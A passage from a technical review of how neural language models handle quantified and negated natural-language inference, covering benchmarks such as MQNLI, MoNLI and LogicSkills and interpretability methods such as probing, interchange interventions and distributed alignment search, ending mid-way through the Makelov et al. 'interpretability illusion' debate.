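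Networks tested on MQNLI ignored word differences that mattered, while a model tested on GQNLI reacted to an irrelevant one. But GQNLI results don't show whether the model or the data is at fault. Cui and colleagues picked examples that were difficult for RoBERTa, which makes low scores more likely, and GQNLI has no matching training set with examples of how "two thirds" or "between 80% and 90%" work. They also found that three types of quantifier account for more than 90% of those in common NLI test sets, so the models had probably seen few examples of the rest.

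### Large language models and quantified inference

Recent tests of large language models use datasets other than MQNLI. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) presents the benchmark closest in content, generated from a part of first-order logic that allows two variables, which is enough for sentences such as "A human chased a donkey that chased it". Like MQNLI, the benchmark removes the help that word meanings could give, by pairing each sentence with a version in nonsense words. The example above becomes "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it".

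The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a model gets several premises and six possible conclusions and has to pick exactly those that follow. In the second, it has to translate a sentence into a logical formula. In the third, it has to construct a *countermodel*, a small imaginary world in which the premises of an invalid argument are true and its conclusion is false. For example, "All Fs are G" and "*a* is G" don't entail "*a* is F". One countermodel has two objects. Both are G, only the first is F, and *a* is the second.

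| Model | Picking conclusions that follow | Building countermodels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2% | 13.3% |
| o3 | 98.8% | 98.7% |

Familiar word meanings made little difference to accuracy at picking conclusions, which averaged 83.0% in English and 84.4% in nonsense words across the ten models tested. All ten date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models probably do at least as well as o3. Scores near 50%, like those of the standard networks on MQNLI, are no longer typical of good models on short quantified arguments.

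An inference is valid if it has no countermodel, so GPT-4o's score of 10% on countermodels suggests that it doesn't pick conclusions by searching for one. Rabern and colleagues see the gap as a sign that such models lack basic logical skills. In their view, o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, has a more systematic set of these skills. But building a countermodel also requires a complete and consistent description of a small world, and people often recognize a bad argument without being able to write down a formal counterexample. Rabern and colleagues acknowledge that their tests measure behavior and leave open how even o3 gets its answers.

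They also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the two supporting skills. Its accuracy at translating sentences rose from 8.3% to 95.0%, and at countermodels from 0% to 23%. Its accuracy at picking conclusions fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, mostly because it gave usable answers less often, though those answers were right about as often as before. BERT, in contrast, gained 34 percentage points on MQNLI from training on phrases. In MQNLI, the task is the same for phrases and full sentences, and BERT trained on both together, while Llama saw no examples of picking conclusions. Training on component skills seems to help much more when the model also trains on examples that combine them.

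None of this meets the fairness standard in the way MQNLI does. Pretraining on the web can only add information, so a failure is no easier to excuse. But a success no longer shows that a model has gone beyond its training data, because textbooks and websites contain many worked logic problems. Fine-tuning experiments give more control, at least over the last stage of training. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned T5 and GPT models on syllogistic logic, in which each sentence has a single quantifier and a proof can link many sentences. When the training data left out the shortest inferences, the models did badly on them, and worst on the very shortest. Models trained on all lengths handled short inferences almost perfectly. BERT had failed in the same way when Yanaka and colleagues trained it only on deeply embedded sentences and tested it on simple ones.

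## Looking inside trained models with probes and swapped states

BERT's high scores on MoNLI's withheld words and on the hardest MQNLI split don't show how it gets from the input to the label. To find out, Geiger and colleagues read information from BERT's internal vectors and swapped those vectors between inputs, on MoNLI in 2020 and on MQNLI in 2021. The two methods gave noticeably different results.

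### Probes and selectivity

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's internal vectors. Suppose we want to know whether BERT represents the relation between "plants" and "flowers". We run BERT on many sentence pairs and save the vector at one location in its grid each time. We label each saved vector with the correct relation, train the probe on these vectors and measure its accuracy. BERT's weights don't change. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they compute each label's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector.

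A high score could mean that the vector represents the relation, or that the probe has learned to work it out from other information. If the vectors preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this problem. They studied ELMo, a recurrent language model, and trained probes to name each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn random tags only by memorizing them word by word. The *selectivity* of a probe is the difference between its two scores:

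selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Two layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second layer than on the first (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify which word a vector belongs to, and a probe can often use the word's identity to predict its part of speech.

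Selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a language model through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags and was the least selective in the comparison, though the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone.

The control task also has to match the shortcut researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed two language models at successive positions in their written reasoning. A probe could do well just by recognizing the position, so the control tasks assigned or shuffled labels separately for each position.

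### What probes find in NLI models

For MoNLI, Geiger and colleagues probed the copy of BERT that they had fine-tuned on negated pairs. They used all 12 rows of three columns in BERT's grid, for a total of 36 locations. One column is above the CLS token, and the other two are above the words that differ between premise and hypothesis. At each location, they trained one linear probe to predict the relation between the two words, ignoring any negation, and another to predict the correct label for the sentence pair.

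The probes for the word relation had high accuracy and selectivity at all 36 locations except the two lowest rows of the CLS column. The probes for the label did well at all locations except the four lowest rows of that column. Geiger and colleagues note that this is consistent with rows 3 and 4 of the CLS column holding the word relation before BERT combines it with the negation.

But the probes succeeded in so many places that they reveal little about where BERT performs each computation. They could predict the correct label from the first row above either word, with eleven layers still to come, and BERT probably doesn't determine its answer that early. Geiger and colleagues also trained and evaluated the probes on all of MoNLI, so the probes, unlike BERT, were not tested on unfamiliar words.

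Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, probed for the other half of the rule, the monotonicity of the context. They introduced the NLI-XY dataset. They joined the vectors of the two terms that fill a context and trained linear probes to predict either the context's monotonicity or the relation between the terms. No context or term pair appeared in both the training and test data. For each property, they trained 20 probes of varying complexity and summarized the results by the accuracy of the most selective one.

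| Model and training data | Probe for monotonicity | Probe for word relation | NLI accuracy on MED | NLI accuracy on NLI-XY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 59% | 84% | 46.1% | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI then HELP | 84% | 76% | 78.2% | 80.7% |
| BART, MultiNLI | 70% | 64% | 46.5% | 60.6% |
| BART, MultiNLI then HELP | 73% | 70% | 77.2% | 79.3% |
| BERT, SNLI | 73% | 51% | 49.4% | 49.1% |
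| BERT, SNLI then HELP | 73% | 51% | 46.1% | 44.8% |

The monotonicity probe for RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI did little better than guessing, given that about half of the test examples have upward contexts. This agrees with the later experiments, in which changing the context hardly affected that model's answers. After RoBERTa trained on HELP, the probe identified monotonicity much more accurately and the model's NLI accuracy rose sharply. Rozanova and colleagues take such results as a sign that an explicit representation of monotonicity is crucial for these inferences.

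The other two models fit this conclusion less well. BART's accuracy on MED rose by 31 percentage points after training on HELP, while the monotonicity probe gained only 3. Monotonicity was as easy to read from BERT as from the improved BART, but BERT did no better than chance on either NLI test. BERT may have lacked the information about word relations that it also needed, since this was hard to read. Or it may have carried information about the context without using it. A probe can't distinguish these explanations.

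### Information that a network carries but doesn't use

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues give an example simple enough to check by hand. A tiny network takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and is supposed to add them up. It computes three internal values:

- h₁ = i + j
- h₂ = i + j + k
- h₃ = k

The output is 0·h₁ + 1·h₂ + 0·h₃, which is h₂. For the input (1, 2, 3), the internal values are 3, 6 and 3, so the output is 6.

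We could set h₁ and h₃ in this network to anything and the output would still be 6. But someone who probed the network would find the sum of the first two numbers at h₁ and the third number at h₃, both with perfect accuracy, and might wrongly conclude that it first adds *i* and *j* and then adds *k*. A control task wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the information really is there. We have to change h₁ and check the output to find out whether the network uses the information there.

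### The negation rule as a causal model

A change to a network's internal state is only informative if we know what should happen as a result. Geiger and colleagues therefore wrote the negation rule as a short algorithm, which they call INFER:

1. Find the relation between the two replaced words and store it as *lexrel*.
2. If the sentences contain "not", return the reverse of *lexrel*.
3. Otherwise, return *lexrel*.

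In MoNLI, *lexrel* is either entailment or reverse entailment. The label is entailment if INFER returns entailment and neutral if INFER returns reverse entailment.

INFER is also a *causal model*, a set of variables with rules for computing each from others, which determines what would happen if we set a variable to another value. Here the variable of interest is *lexrel*. Suppose we run INFER on an example *i*, but replace the value of *lexrel* with the one from another example, *j*. Then

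INFER_{lexrel←j}(i) = INFER(i), if *lexrel* is the same for *i* and *j*,

INFER_{lexrel←j}(i) = the reverse of INFER(i), if it differs.

A memorized list of labels has no step that represents the word relation separately from the negation, so it would contain no state to swap.

### How an interchange intervention works

An *interchange intervention* makes the corresponding change inside the network. It needs a *base* input, a *source* input and a location where the network might store *lexrel*. In BERT, it works like this:

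1. Run BERT on the source input and save the vector at the chosen location.
2. Run BERT on the base input up to that location.
3. Overwrite the vector there with the saved one, leaving all the other vectors in that row alone.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation and record the label.
5. Compare this label with the one INFER gives after the same exchange of *lexrel*.

To see how this could reveal the negation rule, take two pairs of words that Geiger and colleagues use as an illustration, placed here in simple sentences:

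| | Premise | Hypothesis | *lexrel* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The man is not trimming trees. | The man is not trimming elms. | reverse entailment | entailment |
| Source | The girl is holding pugs. | The girl is holding dogs. | entailment | entailment |

We replace the base's *lexrel* with the source's, changing it from reverse entailment to entailment. The base sentences still contain "not", which reverses the new value, so INFER now gives neutral. If BERT stores the word relation at the chosen location and applies the negation later, its label must also change from entailment to neutral.

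Since both examples have the label entailment, this swap can also distinguish a stored word relation from a stored answer. BERT would still answer "entailment" after the swap if the vector carried the source's final label or had no effect.

A single success could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the swap with many bases and sources. They also need swaps that should leave the label unchanged. If we replace the vector for "trees" and "elms" with one for "dogs" and "pugs", *lexrel* stays the same, and so should BERT's answer. If the swap merely disrupted the computation, the answer would sometimes change.

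### Causal abstraction and two scores for a partial match

A simple causal model is a *causal abstraction* of a network when matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. To test for this, researchers first need an *alignment*, a hypothesis about which part of the network corresponds to each variable in the causal model.

Addition gives a complete example. Geiger and colleagues consider a causal model that computes S = x + y and then returns S + z. We run it on the base input (1, 2, 3) but take S from the source input (4, 5, 6). S changes from 3 to 9, and the result is 9 + 3 = 12. If a network stores S at location L, replacing the vector at L with the one from the source must also make it output 12. In general, the test is

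N_{L←s}(b) = C_{S←s}(b) for every base *b* and every source *s*,

where N is the network and C is the causal model. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs to check. The tiny network described above fails this test at h₁. After the swap h₁ is 9, as it should be, but the output is still 6.

The formal definition assigns a separate group of the network's units to each variable in the causal model. Some units may belong to no group. A function τ translates the state of each group into a value of its variable. For every permitted intervention, changing the network and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and applying it to the causal model. The network can have many more internal connections than the causal model, as long as these outcomes match.

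A network like BERT doesn't label all the examples correctly, so no one expects it to match the causal model perfectly. Researchers use two scores to measure how close it comes. The first is the size of the largest subset of examples in which every swap behaves as the causal model predicts. To find it, Geiger and colleagues draw a graph with a dot for each example and connect two dots if the swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then look for the largest *clique*, a group in which every dot connects to every other.

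The second score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of all swaps that succeed:

IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) with N_{L←s}(b) = C_{V←s}(b)) / (number of pairs (b, s) tested),

where V is the variable aligned with L. The first score guarantees a complete match on some examples but ignores the rest. Interchange intervention accuracy covers every example, but it can look good even at a location that the network doesn't use. In MoNLI, half of all base and source pairs have the same *lexrel*, so INFER predicts no change for them. If BERT labeled every example correctly, swaps at a location with no effect would therefore succeed 50% of the time.

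### How much of MoNLI does the rule cover?

Trying every pair of MoNLI examples at all 36 locations would have taken about 260 million swaps. Geiger and colleagues instead ran a random selection of swaps at each location and chose the location where the successes clustered most, which was the third row, above the word that differs in the hypothesis. They then ran all of the roughly 7 million swaps at that location, one for every ordered pair of examples.

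Geiger and colleagues found four separate subsets of MoNLI in which every swap matched INFER's prediction. The subsets have 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, which together make up about 9% of MoNLI's 2,678 examples, and the largest makes up under 4%. The researchers conclude that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation".

To show that such subsets don't arise by chance, they calculate how many cliques of size *k* to expect in a random graph with *n* dots, where any two are connected with probability one half:

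expected number = C(n, k) · 2^{−k(k−1)/2}

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* dots from *n*. With 2,678 dots, the expected number of cliques of any given size above 20 is less than 10⁻⁸, so a clique of 98 is implausible if each swap just makes BERT output a random label.

However, a swap might do nothing, leaving BERT with its original answer, which is what INFER predicts whenever two examples have the same *lexrel*. If all the swaps did nothing, all the correctly labeled examples with one value of *lexrel* would form an enormous clique. The random graph is a poor baseline for this possibility, so Geiger and colleagues dealt with it in their search method. The search first repeatedly discards the example with the fewest successful swaps that changed the label, until all the remaining examples reach a minimum number. It then discards the examples with the fewest connections until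 only a clique remains. They report that each of the four subsets contains many pairs for which the swap affected the label. It would still have been useful to run the same search on BERT before its MoNLI fine-tuning, when it seemed to ignore "not".

The search method can miss larger subsets. No known method can find the largest clique in every large graph in a practical amount of time, and this one is greedy, meaning that it discards examples one at a time and never reconsiders. BERT might also store the word relation in different places for different sentences, while the full set of swaps tested only one place. Or it might use only part of a vector, in which case replacing the entire vector would disturb other information. Later methods address this last problem by looking for particular directions in the vector space. The 9% figure is therefore a lower bound on how much of MoNLI BERT handles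 in this way, and the result isn't evidence that BERT handles the other 91% differently.

The contents of the largest subset are perhaps more important than its size. Its 98 examples involve only 13 of MoNLI's 69 distinct hyponyms. Geiger and colleagues see this as a good sign because it suggests that the subset covers a coherent area of meaning rather than an arbitrary one. But a general rule shouldn't depend on the area of meaning. If BERT stored and reversed the relation for some groups of words and used another method for the rest, it would have learned local rules, which is less than systematicity requires.

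There is also some doubt about what the swapped vector represents. In every MoNLI pair, one of the two words is more general than the other. The vector above the hypothesis word could influence the label by indicating only how general that word is, not its relation to the premise word. For many pairs, INFER would make the same predictions either way. Since Geiger and colleagues selected the subsets from the same swaps they count as evidence, a test on new sentences with the same 13 words would make the result more convincing.

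### Testing the tree behind MQNLI

In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to MQNLI, whose composition tree has many more variables to look for. They tested the tree one node at a time. For each node, they built a simpler causal model that computes the node's value, then computes the label directly from that value and the remaining words. They then looked for a location in the network that matched the node.

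One such node holds the relation between the two object noun phrases. Suppose the base premise is "every baker eats some stale bread" and the hypothesis is "every baker eats some bread". The label is entailment because "stale bread" entails "bread". If the source has "rock" in the premise and "large rock" in the hypothesis, its relation is reverse entailment. Putting that relation into the base changes the predicted label to neutral, because someone who eats some bread need not eat stale bread.

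Geiger and colleagues call a pair of examples *impactful* if the swap changes the causal model's output, as it does here. If the source had "large rock" in the premise and "rock" in the hypothesis, the relation would stay the same, so the pair would not be impactful. They counted a subset only if it included at least one impactful pair, so a location with no effect couldn't qualify.

They sampled 1,000 examples that the network labeled correctly, which gives a million ordered pairs, and ran every pair at each location they considered. For most nodes, these locations were the columns above the words in question and above the special tokens. They used the 11 lower rows of BERT because in the top row only the CLS vector can affect the label. The table gives the size of the largest subset of the 1,000 examples found for each node.

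| Node in the tree | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | 383 | 7 |
| Negation | 214 | 7 |
| Object adjective | 141 | 9 |
| Subject quantifier | 131 | 7 |
| Verb phrase with its object and negation | 118 | 9 |
| Verb | 114 | 4 |
| Verb with adverb | 114 | 4 |
| Object noun | 88 | 7 |
| Adverb | 79 | 14 |
| Object quantifier | 73 | 9 |
| Subject adjective | 67 | 25 |
| Subject noun phrase | 67 | 10 |
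| Subject noun | 55 | 12 |

The BiLSTM, which had done badly on the test set, never had a matching subset of more than 25 examples. This is reassuring about the method because one impactful pair is a weak requirement, and if large subsets were easy to find in any network, the BiLSTM should have had some too. The final version of the paper also reports that the same BERT architecture scored only about 49.1% on MQNLI without pretraining, so pretraining made a large difference to its accuracy.

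The best result for BERT was a subset of 383 examples, using the fourth row above the object adjective in the premise. In those examples, BERT behaves as if it computes the relation between the object noun phrases, stores it at that location and uses it to determine the label. This is much stronger evidence than the MoNLI result, in which the largest subset contained less than 4% of the examples.

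The results for the other nodes are weaker. Working out how two noun phrases are related takes the same steps for subjects as for objects, yet BERT's matching subset has 67 examples for subjects and 383 for objects. BERT may not have one general procedure for both, or it may store the relation between the subjects somewhere the search didn't cover. The subsets for different nodes may also consist of different examples. So even if BERT computes several of these relations in some sentences, the experiments don't establish that it passes them up the tree from node to node.

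Geiger and colleagues also tested whether a slightly different causal model would fit BERT better. They repeated the analysis with 22 alternatives in which the object noun phrase node depended on one more word, or on one or two fewer. All of them gave smaller subsets. Some were much smaller, such as the 88 examples left when the node ignored both adjectives. But an alternative that added the subject noun of the premise gave a subset of 372 examples, only 11 fewer than the original. The swaps are therefore fairly strong evidence that the adjectives matter at this location, but much weaker evidence that the subject noun doesn't.

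### Probes, swaps and gradients compared

Geiger and colleagues probed the same copy of BERT for the relations in the tree, so we can compare the two methods directly. For the object noun phrase, the probes could read the relation at nearly every location, but swaps affected the label in the predicted way at only a few. BERT apparently contains this information in many places where it doesn't use it, as does the tiny network that adds three numbers.

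Measuring selectivity, which is probe accuracy minus accuracy on a control task, didn't remove the disagreement. The control task gave each combination of words a random label, and noun phrases allow so many combinations that the probes couldn't memorize the labels. Control accuracy was therefore close to chance everywhere, and subtracting it lowered all the scores by about the same amount.

Quantifiers and negation had the opposite problem. These words form so few combinations that the probes easily memorized the random labels, and selectivity was near zero. But negation had the second-largest matching subset in the swapping experiments, with 214 examples, so low selectivity does not mean that information is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, says low selectivity leaves open whether the probe relied on spurious features.

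Geiger and colleagues also tried *integrated gradients*, a method that assigns each input feature or internal value a number for how much it contributes to the output. It compares the actual values *x* with a neutral baseline *b* and moves gradually from one to the other. Along the way, it adds up how strongly the output F responds to small changes in feature *i*:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

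Swapping states measures an effect on the model's output, which a probe does not. Geiger and colleagues applied this method to the first layer of BERT, using MQNLI examples in which the premise and hypothesis differ at only one position. That position should matter most because the sentences are otherwise identical. Scores for that position were positive on average and differed reliably from those for a randomly chosen position where the sentences match (p < 0.00001).

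This confirms that BERT responds to the word differences that matter, which the standard networks of 2019 largely failed to do. But the score doesn't identify what a vector represents. For example, a network might add three numbers in two steps, storing x + y in one place and z in another. For the input (1, 2, 3), with zero as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns both places a score of 3. Swapping in values from the source (4, 5, 6) distinguishes them, because replacing the first value changes the output to 12 and replacing the second changes it to 9.

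## Searching for rules spread across many neurons

Each vector in BERT's grid has 768 numbers, one per *neuron*. The MoNLI swaps of 2020 overwrote all 768 at once, which works well only if the vector holds the word relation and nothing else that affects the label. In the upper rows of the CLS column, one vector may have to hold both the word relation and the presence of "not". Swapping the whole vector then replaces both, so we can learn little about either from the new label.

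Swapping a smaller group of neurons would solve this if BERT kept the word relation in, say, the first 64 neurons and the negation in the next 64, but nothing in training encourages that division. Each neuron could carry a little of both variables, and each variable could correspond to a weighted sum of many neurons. Such a sum defines a direction in the vector space, and selecting individual neurons can't isolate it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find these directions.

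### An example with two neurons

The paper illustrates the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two statements are both true. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and the network computes (with rounded weights):

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive number means "both true"

The network answers correctly on all four possible inputs. A natural causal model of the task has one variable for each statement. To test whether h₁ stores the first statement's truth value, we take a base input where only the second statement is true and a source input where both are true. Moving the first statement's value from the source to the base should change the answer to "both true".

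| | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | not both true |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | both true |
| Base with the source's h₁ | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | not both true |
| Base with the source's y₁ | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | both true |

The swap at h₁ fails because h₁ mixes the two statements. If we rotate the axes by 20 degrees, we can describe the same two neurons by y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂, which equal x₁ and x₂. Swapping y₁ and rotating the axes back gives the predicted answer. The network therefore keeps the two statements separate, but along directions that each combine both neurons.

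### How the search works

For two neurons we can find the right angle by hand. DAS finds a rotation of a much larger space by trial and correction:

1. Choose a location in the network and the number of dimensions, *k*, to set aside for a variable of the causal model.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both vectors at that location by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
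4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish.
5. Compare the network's output with the label that the causal model gives after the matching swap, and adjust R slightly to reduce the disagreement.
6. Repeat with thousands of other bases and sources.

If h_b and h_s are the base and source vectors, and *m* is a list with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for each one to keep, the new vector is

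h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − m) · R h_b + m · R h_s].

The search looks for the R that minimizes

Σ CE(N_{R,k←s}(b), C_{V←s}(b)),

summed over bases *b* and sources *s*. Here N is the network after the swap in the rotated space, C is the causal model after the swap of its variable V, and CE (cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the causal model's label. *Gradient descent*, the procedure that normally trains a network's weights, here changes only R. The network itself stays frozen, so the search can't teach it the task.

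Testing every group of neurons instead would be impractical. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing every set of 32 neurons out of 768 would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds, compared with 1,105 seconds for DAS.

### What DAS found on MoNLI

For MoNLI, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model, already trained on MultiNLI, until it labeled all the training and test pairs correctly. They searched only the CLS column, at layers 7, 9 and 11, because a rotation covering every token would have been too large to learn. They compared three causal models: one with variables for the word relation and negation, one with only the word relation, and one with only the identity of one of the two words. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for layers 7, 9 and 11, in that order.

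| Method | Word relation and negation | Word relation only | Identity of one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 64 dimensions | 65%, 96%, 91% | 88%, 100%, 97% | 88%, 94%, 93% |
| DAS, 128 dimensions | 65%, 99%, 92% | 88%, 100%, 99% | 89%, 93%, 92% |
| DAS, 256 dimensions | 67%, 100%, 86% | 91%, 100%, 100% | 88%, 96%, 88% |
| Brute-force search | 60%, 56%, 52% | 64%, 64%, 57% | 50%, 51%, 54% |
| Localist alignment | 51%, 51%, 51% | 47%, 47%, 47% | 50%, 50%, 50% |

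In layer 9, the negation rule fits perfectly. One set of 256 directions behaves like the word relation, and a separate set of 256 like the presence of "not". In layer 7, DAS could swap the word relation alone fairly well, but not together with negation, perhaps because the information about "not" reaches the CLS column later.

These figures are less conclusive than a perfect score suggests. They come from the same swaps used to fit the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. A rotation in 768 dimensions has almost 300,000 independent values, and the searches used 10,000 to 24,000 examples, so the fit could be partly specific to those examples. Accuracy on new swaps, ideally with new words, would be better evidence that BERT follows a general rule.

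The comparison methods are also weak. The brute-force search tried only blocks of adjacent neurons starting at one of five positions. The localist alignment replaces each direction that DAS learned with the most similar single neuron, and it scored about the same as swaps with no effect would. The brute-force results exactly match those the paper gives for a different task, so one of the two rows may be a copying mistake. Such a mistake wouldn't affect DAS's advantage over the localist alignment.

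To check the method, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights. Accuracy did not improve in small networks, but it rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS can't build new behavior from random structure. But the rise shows that a search through a large enough space can raise accuracy by using accidental structure, so a high score is stronger evidence if the same search fails on an untrained network of the same size.

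### The relation between two words, or just the words?

A subspace that behaves like the word relation might encode the relation itself, or it might encode the two words, which later layers would still have to compare. Geiger and colleagues tested this by freezing the rotation for the word relation and training a second rotation inside its subspace. They used the second rotation to look for half of the subspace's directions that could be swapped as if they encoded the identity of one word. In layer 9, 97% to 98% of these swaps succeeded. They conclude that the apparent representation of entailment was really a "data structure" holding two words.

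The same test gave the opposite result for a small network that they trained on an equality task. The network receives four objects and classifies whether the first two match each other in the same way as the last two do (both pairs equal, or both unequal). DAS again found a perfect alignment, with one variable for each pair. But when they looked for the identity of the first object in the subspace that represents the first pair's equality, accuracy was only 50% to 51%, about chance. The network apparently stores whether the two objects match without storing which objects they are.

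On this reading, BERT hasn't carried out the first step of the negation rule by layer 9, even though swaps there match the rule perfectly. The remaining layers might apply a general notion of "more specific than" or look up each pair of words separately.

The evidence that BERT stores the two words is incomplete, however. The new word had to be a hypernym or hyponym of the base's premise word, and the source sentences were then built around new words. If the source also contained that premise word, the source's word relation would be the one the swap was meant to produce, so a subspace holding only the relation would pass the test. BERT could also pass by storing how general each word is, without its identity. It is also unclear which word was swapped, because the paper describes it as the premise word in one place and the hypothesis word in another.

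### Removing a feature, or keeping nothing else

Probes offer another way to choose directions. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, trained linear probes for a feature on the top CLS vector, removed the directions the probes had used, and trained new probes on what remained. They repeated this until the probes did no better than always choosing the most common answer. Then they passed the altered vector to the model's NLI classifier. The altered vector is *x* − Q*x*, where *x* is the original vector and Q is the projection onto all the directions the probes found. Elazar and colleagues had named this method *amnesic probing*.

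They used NLI-XY, where the label depends only on monotonicity and the word relation, so forgetting either should hurt. For RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI and then HELP, it didn't:

| Feature removed | Probe accuracy, before and after | NLI accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Word relation | 80.6%, 40.2% | 79.8%, 79.9% |
| Monotonicity | 87.7%, 41.4% | 79.8%, 79.7% |
| Both, as one combined feature | 64.5%, 20.5% | 79.8%, 80.1% |
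| The entailment label itself | 78.1%, 40.6% | 79.8%, 78.2% |

RoBERTa may have already computed the label by the top layer and no longer use the features behind it, which would explain the first two results. But that can't explain why the classifier still worked after the label was removed. Rozanova and colleagues blame the method. With only two or three classes per feature, the probes remove few directions from a very large space, and the same information may remain in other directions. They warn against concluding that a model doesn't use a feature just because removing it changed nothing. Removing the label from another RoBERTa model did lower its NLI accuracy by 16.5 percentage points, so the method didn't always fail.

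They then did the opposite, keeping only the directions that the probes had found (Qx), which they call *mnestic probing*. Adding back directions for the label or the combined feature quickly restored NLI accuracy, and directions for the word relation were almost as quick. Directions for monotonicity did not work much better than random ones, so the experiment doesn't establish that RoBERTa's classifier uses them. Random directions are an inconsistent baseline, because as few as three sometimes restored full accuracy and sometimes did much worse.

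Probes find directions from which one can read a feature, whether or not the network uses those directions. DAS avoids this problem by selecting directions for their effect on the output, but this criterion also has a weakness.

### Can a swap create a pathway that the network doesn't use?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap in a subspace can have the predicted effect even when the network never uses that subspace for the variable in question. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x*. It has three hidden values:

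- h₁ = x, which the output ignores
- h₂ = 0, which is always zero but would affect the output if it changed
- h₃ = x, which carries the input to the output

The output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals *x*. Now take a base of 1 and a source of 5, and swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. For a direction *v* of length 1, the new vector is

h_new = h_b + [(h_s − h_b) · v] v.

The base vector (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. We would see the same result if the direction stored the input. But the difference between base and source came from h₁, which normally has no effect on the output, and the change in the output came from h₂, which normally never varies. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ "disconnected" and h₂ "dormant", and call the apparent success an *interpretability illusion*.

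They looked for the effect in a real language model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They used DAS to search for a direction that stores which name comes first. They searched inside the *MLP*, a block that processes each position separately, and in the same layer's *residual stream*, the running vector to which every block adds its output. The MLP is a likely place for illusions because at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

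| Part swapped | Average loss of preference for the right name | Answers changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

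Removing the part of the direction that the network ignores eliminates most of the effect in the MLP, as it would in the toy example, but leaves most of it in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues conclude that DAS can find faithful directions, but that its success alone doesn't show that a direction is faithful.

Several of the researchers behind DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They object first that the test for illusions also rejects the correct answer in the toy network. The direction h₃ carries the input, but part of it lies in the space of changes that cancel out in the output. Without that part, swapping 5 into a base of 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect is lost. Makelov and colleagues concede in their own paper that the distinction is artificial in this example, because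 rotating the axes can exchange the roles of the directions. They argue that in a real model the same rotation would mix separate components, such as the MLP and the residual stream.

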